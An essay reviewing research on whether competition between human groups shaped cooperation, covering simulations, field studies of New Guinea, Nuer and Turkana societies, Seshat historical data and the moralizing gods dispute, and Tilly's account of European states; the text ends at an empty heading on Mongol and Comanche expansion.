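Much cooperation takes place between two people who expect to meet again. Efferson and colleagues modelled such dealings in simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each. In their game, one partner gives the other any part of an endowment, the other gives something back, and every gift doubles in value on the way. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's latest gift. Suppose each partner has $10 to give in every exchange:

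- A person with an escalating rule gives more than she received, for example $6 in return for $4. Two such people end up giving everything.
- A person with a de-escalating rule gives less than she received, for example $2 in return for $4. Two such people end up giving nothing.
- A person with an ambiguous rule responds to small gifts with larger ones and to large gifts with smaller ones. She and her partner settle somewhere in the middle.

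Strategies that earned more left more successors. The researchers compared populations that had repeated dealings inside groups, competition between groups but only single exchanges, or both repeated dealings and competition. They also varied six other features, such as the migration rate and the range of possible strategies, and simulated each of the 936 resulting combinations 50 times.

Repeated dealings alone did not sustain cooperation. Escalating strategies often spread at first. Once nearly everyone opened with a full gift, nobody had room to escalate, so the strength of a person's inclination to escalate hardly mattered and drifted at random. Eventually it reached a level at which ambiguous strategies could spread. De-escalating strategies then replaced the ambiguous ones, and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation lasted only when the researchers ruled out ambiguous strategies from the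 start. Extending each relationship from 100 exchanges to 1,000 made little difference.

Group competition alone worked only when three conditions held together. Migration had to be at the lower of the study's two rates, 8 of 24 members per generation. The outcome of a contest had to depend very strongly on which group was richer. And people had to migrate before they played, so that the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest instead of leaving with migrants.

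When both mechanisms operated, high cooperation within groups evolved under a wide range of conditions, including some in which either mechanism alone produced almost none. Repeated interactions made cooperation worthwhile, and group competition stopped it from decaying. Only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups, so a trait that is disadvantageous within groups would need a between-group advantage 13 to 24 times as large as that disadvantage. Escalating strategies did not need such a large advantage, because they already did well inside a cooperative group and needed only some protection against drift. This is equilibrium selection, and it occurred without conformist learning.

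Under the strategies that evolved, people opened with large gifts and escalated with insiders, but opened with small gifts and de-escalated with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two farming peoples who live about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea and have no memory of fighting each other. Each player received five kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer. Players made one anonymous exchange, knowing only their partner's group. Second movers stated in advance how they would respond to every possible gift.

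The odds of a larger opening gift were about six times as high with an insider as with an outsider. Second movers escalated with insiders and de-escalated with outsiders, and only the model with both repeated dealings and competition between groups reliably predicts this combination. But the experiment included neither, so the evidence that they reinforce each other comes from the simulations. The players' behaviour is consistent with a history of both, but people could also have learned from their parents to be wary of strangers for other reasons. Researchers have since repeated the design with language models.

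### Competing harder with neighbours

In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) found that people compete more fiercely with insiders than with outsiders. They had expected the opposite, as we might if people are kinder to insiders. In their game, an attacker and a defender each have ten units and secretly decide how many to spend on the contest. If the attacker spends more than the defender, she takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise the defender keeps it. Both lose what they spend, so their combined earnings are highest when neither spends anything.

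People from 51 countries spent more against compatriots than against foreigners or strangers of unknown nationality, in both attack and defence. The difference was small, about 0.3 units out of ten, but was in the same direction in every country. People also spent less against opponents from more distant countries. Among 552 Kenyans from four ethnic communities, the effect was clear only in defence and did not depend on whether the communities had a history of conflict.

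When 400 British participants played this game and a trust game, on average they trusted their compatriots more than foreigners but also attacked them harder. How much people favoured compatriots in one game did not predict how much they did so in the other. According to Romano and colleagues, the stronger attacks on compatriots emerge when people believe that resources within their own group are scarce. Parochial cooperation therefore does not guarantee peace within the group. Copies of one emulated worker might trust each other completely and still compete hard, since they would all be qualified for the same jobs.

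### Markets, contests and individual morals

Most arguments about whether competition corrupts people concern individuals rather than groups. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which participants could give up money to prevent the death of a mouse. More of them did so when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results.

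Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to settle whether competition affects moral behavior by asking many research teams to design their own tests. They ran 45 of these designs online and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and could win a bonus by reporting more than a rival, so lying helped them win. In another, the best of 25 players at a dull task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

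On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was about −0.085 in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. The true effect varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Three broad features of the designs, such as whether bad behaviour helped people win, explained little of this variation. A single striking experiment, including the one with the mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general. The contests were also brief, online and between strangers, so the results may not apply well to people who compete for years with colleagues they know.

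Some rules make individual competition helpful. In *Competition over Personal Resources Favors Contribution to Shared Resources in Human Groups*, Barker, Barclay and Reeve (2013) let players fight over each other's private money, and the players contributed more to the shared pot and earned more. Private money is presumably less worth keeping when others can take it. In *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, an experiment with 246 students, sellers competed for buyers by promising good returns. When nothing bound the sellers to their promises, they promised too much and buyers lost trust in them. Competition worked better when contracts forced sellers to keep their promises.

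## Field studies of small-scale societies

A clan that lost a war in the highlands of New Guinea could lose its land and break up, whereas players in a laboratory lose a little money when their group loses. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used cases of clans breaking up after defeat to estimate how fast competition between groups could spread a custom.

### How fast groups replaced each other in New Guinea

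Soltis, Boyd and Richerson searched anthropologists' accounts of New Guinea for records of both how many groups lived in a region and how many had disappeared, and found usable counts for five regions. Among the Mae Enga, 5 of 14 clans disappeared in 50 years, or about 18 per cent per generation of 25 years. Estimates for the other regions ran from about 8 to 31 per cent, though the highest rests on the loss of a single group in ten years. Most members of a defeated group survived and scattered to friends and relatives elsewhere, where they took up the customs of their hosts.

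The researchers inferred from these rates that a custom that helps groups would need about 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them. A simplified calculation shows why it takes so long. It assumes that one group in ten has the custom at first and that surviving groups of both kinds split to replace those that fail. The table shows how long the custom then takes to reach nine groups in ten.

| Groups without the custom that fail per generation | Groups with the custom that fail per generation | Time needed |
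|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | about 500 years |
| 10% | none | about 1,000 years |
| 10% | 8% | about 5,000 years |

The estimate of 500 to 1,000 years is therefore close to a best case, in which a group's survival depends on the custom. If many groups fail because of bad luck or small numbers, a useful custom spreads much more slowly. Group replacement at this pace could help explain why societies grew larger over the past ten thousand years, but not why a country's norms change within a century.

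If half the groups without the custom copied it in each generation, nine in ten groups would have it in about 80 years. But a norm is harder to copy than a tool. Suppose a herder's people forbid stealing only from relatives, while their neighbours forbid stealing from anyone who follows the same rule. She gains nothing by adopting the neighbours' rule on her own, because her own people would still steal from her. To benefit, she would have to join the neighbours, or most of her people would have to switch together.

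### The Nuer and the Dinka

The anthropologist Raymond Kelly studied a faster case in *The Nuer Conquest* (1985). The Nuer and the Dinka are neighbouring cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. During the nineteenth century the Nuer roughly quadrupled their territory, mostly at the expense of the Dinka, and absorbed many of the people they defeated.

Kelly traced the expansion largely to marriage customs. A Nuer groom's family owed the bride's family more cattle than a Dinka groom's family did, so the Nuer kept larger herds, needed more pasture and raided their neighbours for both. Their kinship system also allowed more men to fight together.

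The Nuer case is a good example of cultural group selection because the two peoples lived in similar country with similar technology, and one people's customs spread. Those customs were a high bride price and a way of assembling larger war parties. Nothing in the case suggests that the Nuer won by being more honest or that they became kinder to outsiders.

### Turkana raiding parties

The Turkana of northern Kenya, who number about a million, still organise large raids without any central authority. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd collected details of 88 recent raids for *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011). The average raiding party had 315 men, and some had as many as a thousand. The men came from several parts of Turkana territory, and most were neither relatives nor everyday companions. Each risked his life for livestock and grazing land that would also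 benefit people who stayed at home.

This is the free-rider problem in a dangerous form, and some men hang back or desert. Other men in their age group may then beat and fine them. Fewer people may also help a coward when he is in need.

In the Kwatela area, raiding accounts for 20 per cent of all male deaths and half of deaths among adult men. Violence between Turkana causes only about 1 per cent of men's deaths. The raiding figures may not hold for the whole territory. According to the study's supporting information, Mathew recruited nomadic men in a town near an ethnic border because the surrounding settlements faced a high risk of raids.

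Turkana norms make the same distinction between insiders and outsiders. When the researchers described imaginary raids, Turkana men approved of warriors who took animals from another people and disapproved of those who robbed another Turkana territory, although their own territory would have gained in both cases. The norm protects around a million people, most of whom any one herder will never meet, but it also encourages him to raid other peoples.

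Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, found that the Turkana also disapprove of people who fail to punish and of people who punish irresponsibly. This supports Boyd and Richerson's idea that communities sanction those who leave the punishing to others, although Mathew measured what people said about hypothetical cases, not what they did.

Private gain matters too. According to *Intergroup conflict*, a review of fighting between groups in humans and other animals, Turkana who want to raid recruit reluctant men by promising them an attractive share of the spoils. Present-day raids are also not a simple guide to the distant past. Hendrickson, Mearns and Armon (1996) argued in *Livestock Raiding Among the Pastoral Turkana of Kenya* that raiding had changed from a customary practice that helped herders make a living into something more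 predatory.

The Turkana evidence shows that punishment can sustain dangerous cooperation among hundreds of unrelated men without a state. Cultural group selection requires that peoples with weaker punishment lost out to peoples with stronger punishment, and the Turkana evidence doesn't show this.

### Does cooperation follow cultural similarity?

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew interviewed 759 people from four herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, to compare cultural similarity with willingness to cooperate. Participants said whether they agreed with 49 statements about topics such as theft, raiding and family life. They also judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Depending on the version, the stranger came from the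 same clan, another clan or another people.

When F_ST between the participant's group and the stranger's rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would endorse cooperation fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect. Geographic distance had no significant effect of its own, which counts against the idea that people help strangers because they mistake them for familiar neighbours.

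However, cultural and geographic distance were correlated at 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. The cultural measure was also coarse, because Handley and Mathew used the same average of the differences between all four peoples for every story about an unnamed foreign people. Their analysis therefore mainly compares strangers from one's own people with strangers from elsewhere. It can't show that people prefer similar foreigners to dissimilar ones.

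The Samburu, the one foreign people named in the stories, are an exception to the rule. Rendille participants endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to the other clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the Samburu. Their elders may simply have discussed the matter and settled on a useful norm, as the bargaining account would predict.

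Bargaining has been less successful elsewhere in the region. Herders know that raiding harms them, and Turkana elders periodically try to negotiate peace, but the norms still favour raids on other peoples. Handley and Mathew argue that competition between groups explains these norms better than individual self-interest does.

Participants' willingness to cooperate also varied by story. They were most willing to share relief food with a hungry woman or help an injured man get to hospital, and cultural distance reduced their willingness least in these cases. They were least willing to let a stranger sell their cow in town and bring back the money. People with strong norms of mutual aid may still not trust strangers in business.

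### Measured cultural differences

The table compares measured cultural values of F_ST with genetic ones and lists the advantage to the group that a costly trait would need at each value. The figures for neighbouring countries come from Bell, Richerson and McElreath.

| Groups compared | Trait | F_ST | Advantage needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clans and territorial sections within the Kenyan peoples | 49 norms | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
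| The four Kenyan peoples | 49 norms | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10 to 4 |
| Neighbouring countries | Survey answers | about 0.08 | 12 |
| Neighbouring countries | Genes | about 0.005 | 199 |
| 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Congo | Genes | at most 0.002 | at least 499 |

Competition between whole peoples could therefore favour norms that require fairly large individual sacrifices, while competition between clans of the same people could favour only norms that require very small ones. Richerson, Bell and others later examined surveys of political, ethnic, religious and regional groups and regularly found values above 0.01, and above 0.6 for some attitudes.

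The genetic values also weaken Bowles's argument that war favoured genes for altruism, because critics consider his median of 0.076 inflated. If the Congolese figure is more typical, altruism would have to benefit the group about 500 times as much as it harmed the altruist, instead of 12 times.

Researchers rely on surveys because most ethnographers describe what people in a society are supposed to do and not how much individuals vary. Surveys record that variation, but they are an imperfect substitute for measuring norms. They record what people say they believe about subjects such as immigration or religious law, and some estimates use only one or two questions. People in two countries may also answer differently because one country is richer or has a different government, in which case the difference might disappear among migrants within a few years.

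A high average is also weak evidence about any particular norm. Eleven of the 49 Kenyan statements concerned customs that mark group membership, which may have no effect on whether the group prospers. Beheim and Bell also point out that two groups cannot reach a high F_ST on a trait that is rare or nearly universal overall. If a tenth of the people across two equally large villages follow a custom, F_ST is only 0.11 even when all of them live in the same village.

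The measurements show that cultures differ enough for group competition to work, but not that it has worked or which norms it would have favoured.

### Markets, religion and community size

In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues published results from three games played in 15 societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Fiji and townspeople in Missouri. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and an anonymous partner has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the partner can refuse, and then neither gets anything. In the third game, an onlooker can give up some of her own money to fine a player who offers too little.

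The team measured market integration as the share of calories a household bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People in more market-integrated societies made more equal offers. Followers of Christianity or Islam also offered more, though not in every game, and people in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. In the dictator game, the model predicted that a member of a fully market-integrated society with a world religion would offer about 23 percentage points more of the money than someone in a subsistence society with a local religion.

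The results are hard to reconcile with the view that people everywhere treat strangers according to the same inborn rules. They fit the idea that norms of fairness spread along with markets and large religions. But communities that already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to trade, and people who buy their food may be more likely to see a game played for money as a business deal. The games also paired people from the same community, so they measured fairness to unknown neighbours, which may not extend to foreigners.

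### Villages that differ within one people

Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace challenged this line of research in 2011. They studied 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people of central India who forage and farm. Villagers played a public goods game with money and another game with salt. Cooperation varied a good deal between villages, and Lamba and Mace argued that it varied about as much as it had between whole societies in earlier research. Perhaps the differences attributed to culture reflected village size, age and other local circumstances.

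Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, replied that the comparison was wrong. Differences between villages accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in contributions in the Korwa public goods game, while differences between societies accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in an earlier round of ultimatum games. They then separated variation between villages from variation between societies in the data from their newer games.

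| Behaviour | Variation between societies | Variation between communities in the same society |
|---|---|---|
| Offers in the dictator game | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Offers in the ultimatum game | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Offers with an onlooker who can fine | 10% | 4.3% |
| Lowest offer a partner would accept | 29.5% | 1.8% |
| Lowest offer an onlooker would leave unpunished | 37.9% | 2.8% |

These figures counter the claim that villages differ as much as societies do, at least for bargaining games. But Henrich and colleagues also cited the Tsimane of Bolivia to show that public goods games and ultimatum games are not comparable. Among the Tsimane, 27 per cent of the variation in public goods contributions lay between communities. Such a large difference within a single people supports Lamba and Mace's more general point that local conditions matter.

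The two sides also disagreed about what those conditions were. Among the Korwa, older people and those who invited more guests to a festival behaved differently in the game with money, while behaviour in the game with salt varied with village size and with how many adult sisters a person had. Henrich and colleagues thought such results were unreliable, because Lamba and Mace had tried dozens of variables and none predicted behaviour in both games. They accepted that cooperation often falls as villages grow, but wanted to explain how some societies overcame this and kept growing.

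They also pointed out that norms can themselves adapt to local conditions, so a link between behaviour and environment doesn't rule out culture. This is fair, but it makes the cultural explanation harder to test. Researchers would need to follow people who move and see whether they keep the habits of the place they left.

Generosity can differ widely even within one city. Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, ran the dictator game in two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne. Residents of the affluent neighbourhood gave away nearly half the money on average, while residents of the deprived one gave about a tenth. That gap is wider than the gap between the most and least generous of the 15 societies, whose averages ranged from about 26 to 47 per cent. Poverty, or norms that develop under it, may therefore affect generosity as much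 as the society a person belongs to.

People who give generously in experimental games do not necessarily cooperate more in daily life. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that anonymous games have corresponded poorly to real cooperation in small-scale societies, and that the match was better when players knew who would receive their gifts. This is a serious problem for the cross-cultural games, because they rely on anonymity to test fairness to strangers.

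### When people cooperate with outsiders

Recent fieldwork suggests that hostility to outsiders depends heavily on circumstances. In *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, Ross and Pisor (2025) studied two rural Colombian communities where Afrocolombian and Indigenous Emberá people live together. They mapped who socialised with whom and who shared food or money, and used games to measure whether residents would help, exploit or harm particular neighbours.

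Favouritism towards one's own group varied between the two communities and from person to person. Where it appeared, it seemed to depend on beliefs about which group was in greater economic need, rather than on group membership itself. Ross and Pisor studied only two communities, so they cannot rule out other reasons for the difference. But their results count against the view that evolution has made people hostile to outsiders wherever they meet them.

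Trade gives people a reason to treat outsiders well. In Madagascar, for example, Masikoro farmers get much of their protein from Vezo fishers, who rely on the farmers for manioc and maize. Grueter (2026), in *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, reviews many such arrangements and distinguishes two motives. In societies with little trade, people often make friends elsewhere because they may need food or water in a bad year. In market societies, they are more likely to deal with strangers because the opportunities are good and institutions reduce the risk of being cheated.

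Need does not always lead to friendship, however. In a sample of 98 societies, people facing unpredictable food shortages shared more with other households, but not with other communities. Severe shortages can also make groups defend their territory or take food by force. Traditional societies that exchange more food between communities tend to fight less, but trading partners sometimes go to war, and the Turkana's agreements to share pasture and water with neighbours seldom last long. Grueter concludes that the outcome depends less on the resource at stake than on whether existing institutions and local conditions make peaceful exchange possible and worthwhile.

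## Historical databases on war and large states

The Turkana norm against raiding one another covers about a million people, but some ancient empires ruled tens of millions from many ethnic groups. Fieldworkers can't watch an empire form, so researchers use simulations and databases of past societies to study whether war favoured cooperation on this scale.

### A simulation of three thousand years of war

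In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues simulated the version of the theory in which costly institutions survive only because societies compete. They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres wide and covered 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Each farmed square starts as an independent community with a list of traits that are either present or absent. The researchers call these traits ultrasocial because they help hold large societies together but put the smaller groups inside them at some disadvantage. Examples include professional bureaucracies, formal education, world religions and trust between ethnic groups.

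Four things can happen in each simulated year:

1. A community gains or loses a trait. Losses are much more likely. If they were 19 times as likely as gains (an invented figure), only 5 per cent of communities would have any given trait in a world without war.
2. A state attacks a neighbouring square. Its strength is 1 + βUS, where S is its number of squares, U is the average number of traits per square, and β sets how much traits matter. An attacker of strength A beats a defender of strength D with probability (A − D) / (A + D), and always fails if it is weaker. Mountains add to the defender's strength.
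3. A conquered square takes on the victor's traits. This is more likely when the attacker has advanced military technology, and less likely in mountains.
4. A state falls apart into separate communities. Large states do so more often, and states with many ultrasocial traits less often.

Suppose β is 1 and two states on flat land have ten squares each. If the attacker averages three traits per square and the defender one, their strengths are 31 and 11, and the attack succeeds 48 per cent of the time. A state of thirty squares with one trait each would also have strength 31, so in this model a state can make up for poor institutions by being large.

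Military technology here means chariots, cavalry and the weapons that came with them. It spreads outward from the squares beside the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where horse-riding nomads lived. Where it arrives, conquest is more likely to replace the losers' customs, whether by conversion, expulsion or massacre. A conquered square can lose traits the victor lacks as well as gain traits the victor has, so ultrasocial traits spread only because states with more of them win more often.

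To test the simulation, the researchers mapped every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, at 100-year intervals. They counted how often each square lay inside such a state. The table shows how much of the variation in these counts the simulation explains, both in full and with parts removed.

| Version of the simulation | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full version | 65% |
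| Mountains make no difference | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places instead of beside the steppe | 17% |
| Military technology does not affect whether losers take on the victor's traits | 16% |

The simulation therefore reproduces the map only if more destructive warfare spreads from the steppe. It explains about half the variation or more across a broad range of settings. But the maps show only where large states were. Nobody measured the ultrasocial traits, and in the simulation a secret police that held the provinces together would count the same as trust between ethnic groups.

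The simulation in Bennett's *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) has no inherited cooperative traits. Farmers support a class of warriors, who conquer land until they can expand no further. The warriors then fight each other over what they have, which splits the state. States raise their military efficiency when they face a more efficient rival, but are otherwise equally capable. The simulation explains 73 per cent of the variation in a similar set of maps, which also includes nomadic confederations.

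Bennett criticised the 2013 simulation for producing thousands of tiny, short-lived states and for missing the sudden growth of empires after 600 BCE. His own simulation's fit is only partly a prediction, because he placed the first states where they historically arose and chose some settings to match known dates. It also produces too few states in Europe and South Asia after 500 CE, which he thinks culture and institutions may help explain. Both simulations need pressure from the steppe to produce the pattern of large empires. Neither shows whether that pressure selected states with better institutions or only prompted existing states to build better armies.

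### What Seshat records

Much of the data used to test simulations now comes from Seshat, a databank that Turchin recalls launching with his colleagues in 2011 (*Peter Turchin's new book*). Its researchers record details of each society, including its population, the number of ranks in its army, and whether it had coins, courts or helmets. Seshat Databank labels entries as evidenced, disputed, suspected, inferred or unknown, and a separate mark shows whether an expert has approved them.

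The databank is still growing. *The Polaris2025 Seshat Data Release* (François, Chalstrey and colleagues) describes a selection of well-checked societies and variables, which a 2026 release has replaced. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) added maps of more than 1,600 states and other political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024.

### War and farming against other causes

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used Seshat data on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE to compare 17 possible causes of social complexity. They chose the regions so that each of ten parts of the world included places where complex societies arose early, late and in between.

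They measured complexity in three ways. Scale combines a society's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. Hierarchy is the average number of levels in a society's army, administration and settlements. Governance is a count of 11 items, including full-time bureaucrats, examinations for officials, a formal legal code and professional judges.

The researchers then asked which conditions in one century predicted complexity in the next, given how complex the society already was. They handled missing entries and disagreements between experts with multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values so that the results reflect the uncertainty.

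| Possible cause | Effect on complexity a century later |
|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | Strong for all three measures |
| Range of military technology | Clear for hierarchy and governance, weak for scale |
| Farm yields | Moderate for all three measures |
| Time since farming began | Clear for scale and hierarchy, weak for governance |
| Public works, markets, money or writing | None that was reliable |
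| Class divisions or human sacrifice | None that was reliable |
| Belief in gods who punish wrongdoing | None that was reliable |

In the fitted equation, the arrival of iron and cavalry together roughly doubles a society's predicted scale a century later. Empires of more than three million square kilometres appeared in each major region of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) found no major influence in the other direction, from a state's size and governance to its military technology.

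The result is good evidence that military technology helped states grow, but the technology could have done so in two ways. New weapons may have made wars more dangerous, so that only well-organised states survived. Or the first ruler to get them may have used them to conquer the neighbours, as Kamehameha did in Hawaii soon after Western arms arrived. Only the first process is cultural group selection, and the analysis can't distinguish between the two.

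Weapons also survive in the ground better than customs do. If researchers measure one cause accurately and another poorly, a statistical comparison will tend to favour the one measured accurately, even if both mattered equally. Turchin and colleagues reply that the Seshat team put similar effort into coding public works and other functions of the state, but similar effort does not guarantee similar accuracy when the surviving evidence differs so much.

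Recent work has extended the data without settling these problems. *Toward a New Universal History?*, Scheidel's 2026 review of Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), reports that a single dimension captures 79 per cent of the variation in complexity among 536 societies, which means that societies that score high on one measure of complexity usually score high on the others. Scheidel also points out that the Inca empire remains hard to explain, since the Incas had llamas but no horses. In *Multilevel Selection in Cultural Macroevolution*, Turchin concludes that the theory's main predictions "enjoy substantial empirical support". But few of the supporting studies are independent. A survey of the field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used Seshat.

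### The dispute over moralizing gods

A dispute over religion showed how much Seshat results can depend on missing data. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing enabled strangers to cooperate in large societies. If so, such beliefs should appear before societies become large.

In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019), Whitehouse, François and colleagues reported that moralizing gods in their data usually appeared only after a society had passed about a million people. They suggested that such gods might help hold together empires that already existed, and that shared rituals had mattered more at the start.

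The result depended on how the researchers treated missing data. According to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* (2021), 61 per cent of the entries on moralizing gods were "unknown", and the researchers had counted these as absence of belief. Suppose a people of 50,000 worships a punishing god, grows to two million over several centuries and then learns to write. If the new texts are the earliest evidence historians have of the god, and the researchers code every earlier century as godless, belief in the god will seem to have begun after the growth even though it began before.

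Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2019), in *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies*, found that correcting this reversed the order. They also warned that the data still had serious problems, so their result does not establish the opposite order either. *Nature* published their criticism in 2021 as *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper that July, after their own reanalysis had weakened its conclusions (Retraction Watch, 2021). Keio University's press release for the original study, *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019), now carries a notice of the retraction and of a revised version from June 2022.

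The revised paper, *Big Gods did not drive the rise of big societies*, used data on 309 societies. A companion study with broader measures of religious belief, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), also found that moralizing beliefs did not drive social complexity. It concluded that warfare, supported by plentiful resources, had encouraged both. The Seshat team still rejects the Big Gods hypothesis but no longer has its original evidence for a threshold of a million people. The newer conclusion comes from the same databank and many of the same researchers, and nobody outside the project seems to have confirmed it with separate data. *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward* (Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) answered the team's critics by arguing that causal questions about world history need both statistics and the methods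 of traditional historians.

The record is probably even less complete for everyday conduct. For example, a temple inscription may name a god who hates liars without recording how often the worshippers lied.

### From large states to honest people

Suppose that war did drive the growth of states. We would need at least three further findings to conclude that it also made people kinder, more honest or more trusting:

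1. Better institutions helped states win. The 2022 analysis found that more specialised governance modestly raised later farm yields, but it did not test whether well-governed states beat badly governed ones of the same size with the same weapons.
2. The institutions that won depended on decent conduct. A court scores one point whether it protects a peasant's land or returns runaway slaves to their owners, and an examination system may select officials for honesty or for obedience.
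3. People behaved decently when no official was watching. Seshat records whether a society had a legal code, but not whether people obeyed it or trusted strangers.

Turchin and colleagues suggest in their 2013 paper that their simulation may explain why countries with a long history of statehood tend to have better institutions and higher incomes today. This is the closest that work comes to present-day behaviour, and neither institutional quality nor income measures honesty or kindness.

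A state's size doesn't determine how widely it shares power, either. *The Distribution of Power and Inclusiveness across Deep Time*, by Feinman, Carballo and colleagues, separately measures population, hierarchy, concentration of power and the inclusion of citizens in 31 societies. Such data could help test whether competition favoured governments that listened to their subjects.

*Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (2025) provides more direct evidence on the treatment of enemies by comparing societies around the world. It found no strong support for the idea that complex societies kill more indiscriminately because they fight on a larger scale, or for the idea that they kill less indiscriminately because they have formal armies that distinguish soldiers from civilians. The processes that made states larger do not seem to have made them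 consistently more merciful in war.

### Did rulers design institutions for themselves?

Rulers and priests may have built these institutions for their own benefit. On this account, people pay taxes and die in wars because leaders deceive them, often by appealing to feelings that evolved for family. Turchin, in *The 'Big Mistake' and 'Grand Deception' Hypotheses*, attributes a version of this account to the psychologist Steven Pinker and replies with cases in which leaders made sacrifices themselves. In defeats such as Cannae, during Rome's war against Hannibal, a larger share of senators died than of common citizens. Powerful men also came to accept monogamy, although they could have had more children with several wives. Deception also doesn't easily explain why British men kept volunteering in the First World War after it was clear that the war was a slaughter.

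Turchin also complained that the deception account makes no testable predictions. Tim Tyler, a commenter on his post, replied that researchers could test it by comparing propaganda with the facts. Tyler also suggested that leaders can come to believe patriotic ideas that are already circulating, and that ordinary men may have imposed monogamy because polygamy benefited only a few. Turchin answered that most of the societies that adopted monogamy were far from democratic.

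The Roman and British cases are good counterexamples to the claim that elites stay safe while fooling everyone else. But they don't show that the institutions served ordinary people, since a senator could risk his life in a war that also brought his class land and high office. The 2022 analysis doesn't settle whether they did, because it didn't measure who gained from social complexity. It tested whether class divisions or human sacrifice made societies more complex, and found no reliable sign that they did.

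Self-interested rulers and competition between states can also work together. P2P Foundation's *Cultural Multilevel Selection* quotes Turchin's argument that rulers would like absolute power, nobles would rather not pay the ruler, and commoners would rather avoid taxes and military service, but dangerous rivals force them to cooperate. In *Multilevel Selection II*, Turchin makes a similar point about provincial rulers, who would prefer to secede and keep their taxes, but larger states tend to win wars. If this is right, competition restrains a ruler only where mistreating his subjects would weaken the state. A king may stop his officials from stealing because theft leaves his soldiers unpaid, but still tax the peasants as heavily as they can bear.

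## Cases in which competition rewarded conquest and coercion

A king who taxes his peasants as heavily as they can bear usually tells them the money pays for their protection. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared this claim to a gangster's. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges people to reduce it, and he argued that many governments fit this definition because the wars they provoke and the taxes they collect are often the greatest threats their subjects face.

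### War and the European state

Tilly borrowed a hypothetical example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince spends 50 million pounds on keeping enemies out and subjects obedient, but collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose and keeps the other 25 million as profit. Some subjects gain too. A merchant who pays 10 pounds in tax for access to foreign markets has a 5-pound advantage over competitors who pay their own princes 15. Citizens who controlled the government would keep the prince's profit low, while a self-interested monarch would maximize it.

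From about 1500, European rulers fought to hold off competitors, borrowed and taxed to pay for the fighting, and built tax offices, courts and police forces in the process. A state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear. The French crown borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants in 1522, and by 1715 it owed about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years of revenue. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Rulers also disarmed the lords who might have challenged them, so people had less private violence to fear.

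Competition between states favoured governments that could raise money and monopolise force, and subjects who paid their taxes and left the fighting to the state. The main winners were rulers and the landlords, bankers and merchants allied with them. Ordinary people gained most where they resisted, because rulers then conceded legal rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. These concessions came from bargaining within states, and war contributed by making rulers need their subjects' money and service.

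Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". The pattern also does not hold everywhere. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that Latin American governments in the nineteenth century paid for their wars largely with foreign loans and customs duties, and were left with debts instead of strong states. Tilly noted that some twentieth-century governments got their weapons from foreign patrons, and a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' money or service has little reason to grant them rights.

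### Mongol and Comanche expansion

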